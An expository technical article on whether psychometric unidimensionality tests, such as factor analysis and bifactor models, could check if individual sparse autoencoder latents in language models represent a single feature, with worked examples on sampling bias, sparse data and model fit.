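# Testing Sparse Autoencoder Latents with Psychometric Unidimensionality Tests

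## Sparse autoencoder latents, atomic features and scales that measure one trait

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, hope that each direction stands for one thing the model represents, such as a language, a topic or a grammatical role, but it is often hard to tell whether a direction stands for one thing or several.

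Psychometrics, the field that builds and checks exams and questionnaires, has faced a similar problem since Charles Spearman proposed a factor model of intelligence in 1904. Psychometricians need to know whether people's answers to a set of questions depend on one ability or more than one, and they have explicit statistical tests for this. The tests might also work on SAEs, but no published study seems to have tried them on individual SAE directions.

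### Activations, superposition and the SAE

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at every layer. In GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, each vector has 1,280 entries. Researchers first tried to interpret the network one neuron at a time, but this mostly failed because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

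The usual explanation is superposition. A feature, meaning a property the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If the model represents far more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, but they can be nearly so if they overlap on the same neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

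If the hypothesis is roughly right, each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large stock, and the job is to find the stock. Write $h$ for an activation vector. An SAE first encodes it,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and then decodes the result,

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

The vector $z$ usually has many more entries than $h$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero and leaves none negative. The two $b$ vectors are learned offsets. Each unit $i$ of the SAE is called a latent. Its activation $z_i$ changes from token to token, while its decoder direction $d_i$, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, stays fixed. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary. Much of the literature calls latents "features", but it helps to keep the terms separate because a latent may not match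 a feature of the model.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The other term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. In the standard version, $S(z)$ is the sum of the activations (the $L_1$ norm). Counting the active latents would be more direct, but the count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to reduce the number of active latents. The standard version also fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by halving all the activations and doubling the length of all the directions, without making the activations any sparser. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input (TopK).

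In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. On average, only 35 to 44 latents were active at a time. Researchers find out what a latent responds to by collecting the texts that activate it and reading them, or by having another language model read them and write a description.

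Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. It favours accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and any correspondence between latents and features has to come as a by-product. Recent surveys are fairly guarded about how often it does. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as a standard tool with systematic failure modes, and report that a new random seed often leaves fewer than half of the latents the same. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that four achievements need separate evidence:

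- recovering the structure that is really there;
- giving latents descriptions that predict when they fire;
- identifying computations the model actually uses;
- being useful for some task.

Atomicity falls mainly under recovery, which is the hardest of the four to check in a real model because nobody has a list of the true features. Recovery can be measured on synthetic data, where the features are known. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 known features at $k=20$ and 23.4% at $k=50$.

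### Monosemantic, atomic and canonical

A latent is monosemantic if the inputs that activate it share one coherent meaning. It is atomic if it doesn't break down into simpler features that the model also represents. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set does as well), complete (it leaves no feature out) and atomic.

A latent can be monosemantic without being atomic. In an example that Leask and colleagues use, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might instead have nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Only blue squares activate the "blue square" latent, so it is monosemantic. But it is not atomic, because the network represents blue and square separately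 and uses each in other combinations, such as blue circles and red squares.

The sparsity penalty pushes training towards the nine-latent version, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the directions for blue, $c$, and square, $s$, both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the network represents a blue square as $h = c + s$. The six-latent SAE reconstructs $h$ with two activations of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. The nine-latent SAE has a latent with direction $(c+s)/\sqrt2$, so it needs only one activation of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are exact, so the nine-latent SAE has the lower loss even though none of its latents is atomic.

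This depends on blue and square always occurring in the same proportion. Suppose another input gives $h = c + 2s$. The blue-square latent now leaves a squared error of at least 0.5, while separate latents for blue and square can reconstruct $h$ exactly, so which dictionary has the lower loss depends on $\lambda$. We would therefore expect composed latents mostly where the underlying features occur together in fairly fixed proportions.

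A latent can fail to be atomic in ways other than composition. It can mix unrelated meanings. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, found a latent in GPT-2 large that fires on both the "too" of "it was too hot" and the "too" of "me too". A latent for a specific case can also absorb part of a more general feature. For example, a latent for the word "short" can take over from the latent for words that start with S, which then fails to fire on "short". Finally, a latent can capture only part of a feature that needs several dimensions, such as a day's position in the weekly cycle.

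This matters because people steer models by turning a latent's activation up or down to change the output. Levinson points out that steering with a latent that combines two concepts affects both, even where only one was wanted.

The usual quality checks do not reliably catch the problem either. In fuzzing, a common check, a judge model uses a latent's description to tell real activating examples from altered ones. Scores range from −1 to +1, with 0 for guessing. Levinson's mixed "too" latent scored 0.727. When Levinson trained a second SAE with a penalty against blending, two latents split the senses of "too" between them and scored 0.681 and 0.174. The mixed latent scored higher than either, presumably because "fires on the word *too*" is so easy to apply. The average over the whole dictionary still rose with the penalty, from 0.230 to 0.248, so fuzzing is somewhat sensitive to blending.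 There is room for a test that measures how many things are behind a latent rather than how easy the latent is to describe.

### Items, factors and local independence

Suppose a teacher gives 200 pupils an arithmetic test with four questions, two bare sums and two word problems. In psychometric terms, the questions are items and the pupils are respondents, and the results form a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. If the teacher uses each pupil's total mark as a measure of arithmetic ability, the four items make up a scale. The total makes sense as a measure of one thing only if the items have one thing in common. Otherwise, two pupils with the same total might differ in what they can do.

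The common factor model turns this into something one can check. Let $x$ be the vector of one pupil's item scores, each expressed as a deviation from the item's average. The model is

$$x = \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\eta$ holds the pupil's values on one or more factors, the unobserved variables that the model posits to explain why item scores go together. The matrix $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, which give the strength of each item's dependence on each factor. The vector $\varepsilon$ holds whatever is peculiar to each item, including luck. (Psychometricians often call a factor a latent variable, which has nothing to do with the latents of an SAE.)

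Nobody observes $\eta$, but the model still has testable consequences. If the factors are uncorrelated with the errors, the cross terms vanish when one works out the covariance matrix of the items, and what remains is

$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda' + \Psi,$$

where $\Phi$ is the covariance matrix of the factors and $\Psi$ that of the errors. The model takes $\Psi$ to be diagonal: the errors of different items are unrelated. All the covariance between different items has to come through the factors.

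A set of items is unidimensional if a single factor is enough to explain the correlations between them. If every item and the factor are rescaled to have variance 1, this model implies that the correlation between items $i$ and $j$ is the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. For example, if the two sums had loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on arithmetic ability and the two word problems had loadings of 0.6 and 0.5, the sums should correlate at 0.56 and the word problems at 0.30.

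Suppose that every correlation comes out as predicted except the one between the word problems, which is 0.50. No set of loadings would then let a single factor fit the data. With one factor, $r_{12}r_{34}$ and $r_{13}r_{24}$ must be equal, since both are the product of all four loadings, but here the former is $0.56\times0.50 = 0.28$ and the latter is $0.48\times0.35 = 0.168$. Adding a second factor, uncorrelated with arithmetic ability, can make the model fit. If the word problems load 0.5 and 0.4 on it, it adds the missing 0.20 to their correlation and changes no other. Reading ability is an obvious candidate for this factor, but the correlations alone can't identify it, and rotated versions of the two factors would fit just as well. With only 200 pupils, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.05, so a real test must also check whether the gap is larger than chance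 would produce.

Local independence is another way to state the same condition. In *Item Response Theory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) define it for right-or-wrong answers to mean that responses to different items are independent, given a person's level on the trait. Suppose half the pupils in a class are strong and get each of two sums right 80% of the time, while the other half are weak and get each right 20% of the time. Within each half, success on one sum is unrelated to success on the other. Across the whole class, each sum has a success rate of 50%, so if the items were unrelated, 25% of pupils would get both right. Instead, 34% do (the average of 64% and 4%). The items are correlated only because the pupils differ in ability.

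In the test with word problems, by contrast, some correlation remains among pupils of equal arithmetic ability. It is about 0.29, which is the unexplained 0.20 divided by the spread that arithmetic leaves in the two items. Better readers tend to do better on both word problems. Chen and colleagues review item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models such right-or-wrong answers directly, and note that its models can be viewed as factor models for categorical data.

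Real tests are never perfectly unidimensional, so psychometricians use rules of thumb to decide whether a test is close enough. *A Rasch analysis of the High Potential Trait Indicator*, which studies a personality questionnaire, fits the one-trait model and then looks for patterns in the residuals, the variation the model fails to explain. If the largest pattern has an eigenvalue of 2 or more, there may be a further dimension. An eigenvalue of 2 means the pattern has about as much variance as the residuals of two items. Unidimensionality also depends on the respondents. If all 200 pupils read equally well, the word problems would show no excess correlation and the test would pass, even though pupils would still need to read to answer them.

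### Two questions about SAEs

An SAE's decoder and the common factor model both represent an observed vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, with hidden quantities as the weights. But a factor model normally has far fewer factors than items, and every factor can vary across all respondents. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation vector has entries, and nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Because of these differences, results about one model need not hold for the other.

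The case of the equally good readers suggests that tests of unidimensionality will have difficulty finding some latents that are not atomic. A test that uses correlations can separate two things only if they vary separately among the respondents. The two senses of "too" vary separately, since a given "too" normally has only one of them, but blue and square don't, at least among the inputs that activate a blue-square latent, because all of those inputs are both.

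Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete set of atomic latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. That is much more agreement than one would expect if each size divided the activations in its own way.

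However, a match here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and in the toy example the blue-square direction has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$ with the direction for blue. All six atomic latents of the small SAE would therefore have matches in the nine-latent SAE, even though it contains no atomic latents. A stricter criterion, which counts a match only if neither direction has any other candidate, would reject all of these pairs. When Peng and colleagues applied that criterion to SAEs trained on different data, the share of matching directions fell only slightly, from 26–59% to 25–57%. Matches like the one between blue and blue-square are probably too rare in those SAEs to explain the agreement.

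## What would serve as items and respondents when a single latent is tested

A latent gives one number per token. If an auditor keeps only its highest activation in each text, the result is a table with one column of scores, which has no correlations for a factor to explain. Two or three columns would also be too few. The one-factor model has one loading per item, so with three items it can usually match the three correlations exactly. With four items it has only four loadings to match six correlations, so it can fail to fit. Testing a latent therefore takes at least four detectors related to it, which serve as the items, and a set of texts, which serve as the respondents. The choice of detectors and texts affects what a pass or a failure would mean.

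### Where the items could come from

The most direct source of items is a larger SAE. To test a latent from an SAE with 4,096 latents, an auditor could train another with 65,536 latents on the same activations and pick the latents whose decoder directions are closest to that of the latent under test. Their activations would be the item scores, and texts would be the respondents. The auditor would not have to guess in advance which features the original latent mixes. If it mixes two, the larger SAE probably has separate latents for each, and these should form two groups that vary separately.

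However, finer latents do not behave much like exam questions. A pupil who is good at arithmetic tends to get all the sums right, whereas the sparsity penalty encourages latents to fire at different positions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes pairs of latents that have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts, a pattern it calls feature sharding. In one pair, from an SAE trained on the small open language model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of 192 texts, they fired at 316 and 57 positions respectively, with only 7 in common. Yet adding either direction to the model's activations, at positions where neither latent was firing, made "aim" more likely as the next word by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang chose that word after an exploratory search, so this is modest evidence that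 the two directions have the same function. A correlation test with these latents as items would still indicate two separate features, even though they may be parts of the same one.

An auditor who already suspects what the parts are can instead build detectors for them, usually linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. Several probes can target the same part, so they will tend to fire together, just as answers to questions about one ability tend to be correlated. Probes can also be more accurate than latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from known features and found that probes detected the more common features with an average F1 score of 0.974 (1 is perfect), while the best SAE reached about 0.88. However, probes only cover the parts that somebody has thought of.

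Judges could also supply the scores. Each row would be a text that activates the latent, each column would be a judge, and each entry would be a rating of how well the text fits in with the others. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) collected judgements of roughly this kind. Judges saw four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and were asked to pick the odd one out. On 105 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model, the researchers themselves picked correctly 64% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores ranked the latents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

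This is good news about the judges, but it doesn't help a unidimensionality test. If judges agree about which texts look alike, one factor will explain their ratings no matter what the latent represents. For example, they would presumably all accept both senses of Levinson's "too" latent.

The individual questions may be more informative than the average over questions that Paulo and Belrose used, because an average cannot separate a latent that mixes triggers from one that is vague. Suppose a latent fires equally often on two unrelated triggers. Of the possible sets of four activating texts, one in eight will contain a single trigger, three in eight will split two and two, and half will split three and one. With a three-to-one split, the judge sees two odd texts rather than one. So a mixed latent should score well on some questions and badly on others, while a vague latent should score badly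 on most.

Another option is to train several SAEs with different random seeds, find the latent in each that best matches the one under test, and treat the matches as items. This is like asking pupils the same question several times in different words. A good one-factor fit would show that the matches tend to fire on the same inputs, but not that the latent is atomic, since a blue-square latent that turned up in every run would fit just as well.

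### The effect of keeping only texts where the latent fires

Since researchers already collect the texts on which a latent fires, it would be natural to use those texts as the respondents. A constructed example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose two unrelated triggers, A and B, each occur in 1% of texts, independently of each other, and the latent fires on any text that contains either. In 10,000 texts one would expect these counts:

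| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 1 | 99 |
| A absent | 99 | 9,801 |

Over all 10,000 texts, the correlation between A and B is 0. The latent fires on 199 of them. Among those 199, any text without A must contain B, because otherwise the latent would not have fired. Nearly every text with A lacks B.

To get the exact correlation, let each trigger have frequency $p$. The latent fires on a share $q = 1-(1-p)^2$ of texts. Among the firing texts, each trigger has frequency $p/q$, and both occur together with frequency $p^2/q$. The covariance is therefore

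$$\frac{p^2}{q} - \frac{p^2}{q^2} = -\frac{p^2(1-q)}{q^2}.$$

Since $q - p = p(1-p)$, the variance of each trigger is

$$\frac{p}{q}\left(1-\frac{p}{q}\right) = \frac{p^2(1-p)}{q^2}.$$

Dividing one by the other, and using $1-q = (1-p)^2$, gives

$$r = -\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p} = -(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.01$, the correlation is −0.99, and it approaches −1 as the triggers get rarer. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

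A correlation of −0.99 might look like strong evidence of two separate things. But the one-factor model can accommodate it easily, with a factor on which the items have loadings of opposite sign. Suppose there are two detectors for each trigger, and each detector misses its trigger 10% of the time, at random, and never fires otherwise. The correlations between detectors are then as follows:

| Sample | Same trigger | Different triggers |
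|---|---|---|
| All texts | 0.899 | 0 |
| Firing texts only | 0.817 | −0.809 |

The one-factor model failed for the arithmetic test because $r_{12}r_{34}$ and $r_{13}r_{24}$ differed, and the same check applies here. Items 1 and 2 are the detectors for A, and items 3 and 4 are the detectors for B. Over all texts the products are 0.81 and 0, so the one-factor model correctly fails. Among the texts where the latent fires they are 0.67 and 0.65, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 199 texts. The latent therefore passes as unidimensional, with "A rather than B" as the single factor.

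More generally, $m$ rare triggers produce $m$ factors over all texts but only about $m-1$ among texts where the latent fires, because one of the triggers must be present for it to fire. An atomic latent produces no factor among the texts where it fires, because its one trigger is present in all of them and the detectors differ only by their errors.

In real data, the correlation between the two Pythia latents' firings also depends on which token positions are included. The sample had at most 24,576 positions, so the reported counts imply a correlation of roughly +0.05 over all positions. Over only the positions where at least one of the latents fired, the correlation is −0.93.

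Restricting the sample further, to the texts that activate a latent most strongly, also makes the latent look more coherent than it is. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, human accuracy rose from 64% overall to 78% on the strongest activations.

An audit should therefore use a sample that represents all texts, including those where the latent is silent. If the latent is rare, simple random sampling would waste most of the effort on silent texts, so it makes sense to collect extra firing texts and weight each text by the inverse of its probability of selection. Without the weights, a sample with equal numbers of firing and silent texts would still give a correlation of about −0.32 between A and B in the example.

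Using all texts also helps with composed latents. Blue and square vary separately once the sample includes blue circles and red squares, so a test with detectors for both would find two factors. But the latent now affects the test only through the choice of detectors. Two factors would show that blue and square are separate properties, and the auditor would still have to check whether the latent fires on either property or only on the combination.

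### Zeros, a floor at zero and too many rows

When the sample includes all texts, almost every entry in the table is zero, which distorts ordinary correlations. Suppose one detector fires on 1% of texts and another on 0.1%, and the rarer one fires only when the more common one does. The two are as closely related as their frequencies allow, but their correlation is only 0.31. Factor analysis of such a table tends to group items by how often they fire rather than by what they respond to.

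Psychometricians have the same difficulty with easy and hard questions. Their usual remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes each yes-or-no score records whether a hidden normal variable passes a cut-off, and estimates the correlation between the hidden variables. This method needs a reasonable number of cases in every cell of the two-by-two table. Two independent detectors that each fire on 0.01% of texts would fire together about once in 100 million texts. In a sample of a million, the cell for joint firing will almost certainly be empty, whether the detectors are independent or mutually exclusive.

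Tetrachoric correlations can also fail when respondents are scarce. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed the answers of 29 language models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The tetrachoric matrix was not positive definite, which ruled out confirmatory factor analysis. In such a matrix, some weighted sum of the items would have zero or negative variance. An SAE audit has plenty of respondents, but empty cells could easily cause the same failure.

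Activations also cannot go below zero. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes the last step of the encoder as a projection onto a set of permitted vectors, which in the standard ReLU design are those without negative entries. A text that narrowly fails to activate a latent therefore gets the same score of zero as an unrelated text, whereas under the common factor model, scores should rise and fall in proportion to the factor.

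An auditor could use the scores from before the projection, which are continuous and can be negative. But nearly all of those scores lie below the cut-off, where much of the variation probably comes from unrelated features that overlap with the latent's direction. The correlations would then mostly reflect that overlap.

The projection creates a further problem for items from a larger dictionary. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest latents active, so a latent can be zero merely because others were stronger. This violates local independence for reasons unrelated to the features. Hindupur and colleagues also show that an SAE's design limits what its latents can capture. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept that needs a curved boundary. If the test finds two factors, they might therefore reflect the design of the larger SAE rather than a mixture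 in the latent under test. Repeating the test with items from an SAE of a different design would help check for this.

Finally, tests of exact fit are useless at this scale. They ask whether the one-factor model is exactly true, and with a million texts the standard error of a correlation near zero is 0.001. An unexplained correlation of 0.01, which no one would care about, lies ten standard errors from zero. Hardly any real set of items is free of such small deviations, so the test would reject atomic and mixed latents alike. (Tokens from the same text are not independent, so counting tokens as respondents would exaggerate the evidence even more.)

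The alternative is to measure how badly the model fits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which applies psychometric models to safety benchmarks, uses three common criteria:

- RMSEA measures the misfit of the model, with values below 0.06 conventionally counting as close fit.
- CFI compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and should exceed 0.95.
- Parallel analysis keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would produce.

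On the paper's table of eight scores, CFI and one version of parallel analysis indicated three factors, another version indicated two, and RMSEA never reached close fit. Parallel analysis would also count too many factors in an SAE audit. With a million rows, the eigenvalues of random data barely exceed 1, so almost any trace of structure would count as a factor.

These criteria also do not correct for a bad sample. In the four-detector example, with the scores treated as continuous, the one-factor model has an RMSEA of about 0.9 over all texts. Among only the texts on which the latent fires, the RMSEA is about 0.04, a close fit by the usual convention.

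### The atomic interpretable unit benchmark

Zhang and Wang encountered the sampling problem while building a different kind of audit, a benchmark that tests whether an SAE's latents form a basis of "atomic interpretable units". They use this term for units to which an explanation can assign influence directly, without dividing them further. Atomicity in this sense depends partly on the level of detail chosen for the explanation, so it is weaker than indivisibility in the model. They derive five criteria: latents should not duplicate each other, they should together cover all the concepts, each should stand for one concept, none should be dead (never firing), and few should fire on any given input.

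The sampling problem arises when researchers test whether a latent's description predicts its firing. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up only about 0.01% of tokens. A random validation sample will probably contain neither; for a sample of 100 tokens, the chance is 99%. A description that mentions only Socrates then gets a perfect score, because "does not fire" is the right answer for every token.

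Their own score, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), avoids this by sampling texts according to activation strength. For each latent, a language model writes a description from the 20 texts that activate it most. A judge then uses this description to rank three other texts by activation, one each from a high, a middle and a low activation group. The score is the share of rankings that are completely correct, so guessing would give about 17%.

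Dominance determines which latents the audit examines. The dominance of latent $i$ on input $x$ is its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}.$$

Zhang and Wang average this over inputs, divide the latents into quarters by dominance, and sample 20 from each. This ensures that the few latents that account for much of the activation are sampled separately. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often, out of thousands, account for 7.8% of the activation on an input. Dominance does not enter any latent's own score.

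They applied the benchmark to more than 600 SAEs from seven families, sampling over 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest 64.1%, and the dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference is small but fairly robust. It remained when they compared latents that fire about equally often, and when they used other language models to write the descriptions or judge them. Longer descriptions did not close the gap either, as they might have if dominant latents simply had too many triggers to list in 15 words.

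Whether the deficit extends to larger models is less clear. It appeared in 75% of the SAEs tested on Gemma-2-9B, but in only 41.7% on Qwen3-8B, 50% on Qwen3-14B and 41.7% on Qwen3-32B. If dominance made no difference, one would expect it in about half of the SAEs.

Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the dominant quarter had 1.64 times its proportional share of redundant connections. But blue and blue-square would also match at this threshold, so some of these pairs could be a feature and a composition that contains it rather than two copies of one feature.

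DAME penalizes a description that leaves out Los Angeles, because the judge will then rank texts about Los Angeles too low when they strongly activate the latent. But it would not penalize "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" for naming two things. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a good score shows that a description predicts activations but "does not itself test injectivity", meaning whether the latent has only one concept. DAME also draws most of its texts from those where the latent fires. That sample is reasonable for testing a description but would be wrong for a factor analysis.

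Zhang and Wang's experiments with artificial data address mixtures more directly. They generated activations from 128 known concepts, trained 105 SAEs on them and looked for the target that best matched each latent's activations. For the dominant quarter of latents, the average correlation was 0.447 with the best single concept, 0.616 with the best "A or B" and 0.143 with the best "A and B". The other latents had lower correlations in the same order. "A or B" has an advantage over single concepts because there are 8,128 pairs and only 128 single concepts to choose from, although Zhang and Wang chose each target on one half of the data and measured the correlation on the other. But "A and B" has just as many candidates, and its correlations were much lower. At least in this setting, latents seem to resemble the Socrates and Los Angeles case much more than the blue-square case.

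### Measurement theory so far, and data with known features

Nobody appears to have published a factor analysis of an individual latent. The psychometric studies of benchmarks use language models as respondents and benchmark questions or scores as items. The closest work on SAEs, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), examines scores for whole SAEs.

Chanin tested six standard SAE metrics for reliability and validity, as a psychometrician would test an exam. To check reliability, he computed each metric five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The most stable metric varied by 0.2% of its average. One version of Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures whether removing some latents harms one classifier more than related ones, varied by 23%. To check validity, he used artificial data with known features and included a perfect SAE built from the true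 directions. On Spurious Correlation Removal, which measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. A test for individual latents could go wrong in the same way, so researchers should try it on cases with known answers before relying on it.

Chanin's artificial data came from SynthSAEBench, and it would suit this purpose well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the user knows which features fire on every sample. To decide this, the generator first draws

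$$g = F\epsilon + \sqrt{\delta}\odot\eta,$$

where $\epsilon$ contains 25 shared random variables, $\eta$ contains one separate random variable per feature, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold. This is the common factor model with a cut-off, which is just what tetrachoric correlations assume. The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does and at most one of a parent's children can fire at a time. These rules recreate the problem of latents that take turns, and users can switch them off to see how much harm they do.

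Calibration would be fairly simple. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, which makes latents more likely to mix features. One could use the known feature firings to sort latents into those that follow one feature and those that follow several, run the unidimensionality test without that information, and count the false alarms and misses. One could also produce mixed latents deliberately. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by the same two researchers, found that when an SAE has too few active latents and the features are correlated, its latents mix the features according to the sign of the correlation. Other researchers have begun to use SynthSAEBench too. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) varies the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to study superposition.

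Good results on such data would not guarantee good results on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that every feature in their benchmark is a single direction, which may not be true of real models, and that nobody knows how many features the benchmark should have or how strongly they should be correlated. The benchmark also contains no text, so it could calibrate tests that use latents or probes as items, but not tests that rely on judges.

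## Bifactor models and omega coefficients for a latent that fires in three kinds of context

In a constructed example, an SAE latent fires on texts about San Francisco, and an auditor finds that these texts are of three kinds, covering the city's landmarks, its technology firms and its sports teams. The latent may represent the city itself, or it may be a mixture of three narrower concepts that all involve the city. The description "San Francisco" would predict the latent's activations well in either case.

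The auditor trains nine linear probes, three for each context. The landmark probes detect the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the cable cars, the technology probes detect Salesforce, Uber and Airbnb, and the sports probes detect the Giants, the 49ers and the Warriors. The probes are the test items, and the texts in a representative sample are the respondents. Each probe gives every text a continuous score, and the auditor rescales each probe's scores to have variance 1 across the sample.

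Suppose two probes for the same context correlate at 0.61, and two probes for different contexts at 0.36. A single factor can't produce this pattern. If probes 1 and 2 are about landmarks and probes 3 and 4 are about technology, a single factor would make $r_{12}r_{34}$ equal to $r_{13}r_{24}$, but the first is 0.37 and the second is 0.13. The contexts are still related, since otherwise probes for different contexts would correlate at 0. The bifactor model describes this pattern with a general factor shared by all the probes and a separate factor for each context.

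### The bifactor model

In a bifactor model, each item depends on a general factor $G$ and on one group factor. For item $i$ in context $c$,

$$x_i = a_iG + b_iS_c + e_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the general loading and $b_i$ the group loading. All the factors have variance 1, and neither the factors nor the errors correlate with one another. The correlation between two items is therefore

$$r_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_ia_j + b_ib_j & \text{in the same context,}\\ a_ia_j & \text{in different contexts.}\end{cases}$$

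General loadings of 0.6 and group loadings of 0.5 give the correlations above, which are $0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61$ within a context and $0.36$ between contexts. The two factors together explain 0.61 of each item's variance, and the remaining 0.39 is specific to the item. $G$ can naturally be read as how much a text concerns San Francisco. The sports factor is then whatever makes the three sports probes correlate among texts that concern the city equally.

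Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford proposed the model in 1937. *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment* explains that they wanted to separate Spearman's general factor of intelligence from factors for particular domains. The Holzinger-Swineford data set has scores for 301 children on 24 tests meant to cover five abilities. According to *Model Specification Searches in Structural Equation Modeling Using Bee Swarm Optimization*, a bifactor model with only four group factors, and none for the tests of mathematical deduction, fitted better. Similarly, if the San Francisco sports probes had nothing in common beyond the city, they would load on $G$ alone.

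If the auditor already knows which probes belong together, the loadings follow from the correlations. Take one probe from each context, say items 1, 4 and 7. Only $G$ connects them, so

$$a_1^2 = \frac{r_{14}\,r_{17}}{r_{47}} = \frac{0.36\times0.36}{0.36} = 0.36,$$

and $a_1 = 0.6$. Subtracting 0.36 from the correlation within a context leaves 0.25 for the group factor, so $b_1 = 0.5$. Real correlations never agree this neatly, and different triples would give slightly different answers. Software therefore usually looks for the loadings that come closest to all the correlations at once. In maximum likelihood estimation, it minimises

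$$F = \ln|\Sigma| + \operatorname{tr}(R\,\Sigma^{-1}) - \ln|R| - n,$$

where $R$ is the observed correlation matrix, $\Sigma$ is the matrix that the loadings imply and $n$ is the number of items. $F$ is zero if the two matrices are identical. (Bifactor models tend to fit almost anything, so a small $F$ is weak evidence that a general factor exists.)

If the auditor doesn't know the grouping, the usual method is the Schmid–Leiman transformation, which John Schmid and John Leiman published in 1957. It starts from a second-order model, in which the general factor affects items only through the group factors. The steps are easy to follow in the San Francisco case:

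1. Fit three factors that may correlate with each other. Each probe loads $\sqrt{0.61} = 0.781$ on the factor for its context, and the context factors correlate at $0.36/0.61 = 0.59$.
2. Fit one factor to those three correlations. Each context factor loads $\sqrt{0.59} = 0.768$ on it.
3. Split each context factor into the part that comes from the general factor and the rest. The general loading of a probe is $0.781\times0.768 = 0.6$, and its group loading is $0.781\times\sqrt{1-0.59} = 0.5$.

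This recovers the right loadings here, but step 3 splits every probe's loading in the same proportion within a context, so the method requires all of those probes to have the same ratio of general to group loading. Real probes may not meet that requirement. For example, cable cars also run up ski slopes, so the cable-car probe might be a good sign of tourism but a poor sign of San Francisco, while Alcatraz is a good sign of both. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025), in *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, call the transformation "flawed and likely to fail" for this reason.

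Their alternative learns the structure from the top down. It starts with the general factor, looks for groups of items below it, then looks for smaller groups within those, and stops when no factor has any further "child factors". A bifactor model is such a structure with two layers. To be identifiable, a factor needs at least three items, or at least seven if it has children, so three contexts require at least nine probes. Qiao and colleagues prove that the structure is unique under certain conditions, including that no two items in a group have proportional loadings. The round numbers in the San Francisco case break that condition, so the proof doesn't cover it, although the loadings can still be calculated from the correlations when the grouping is known.

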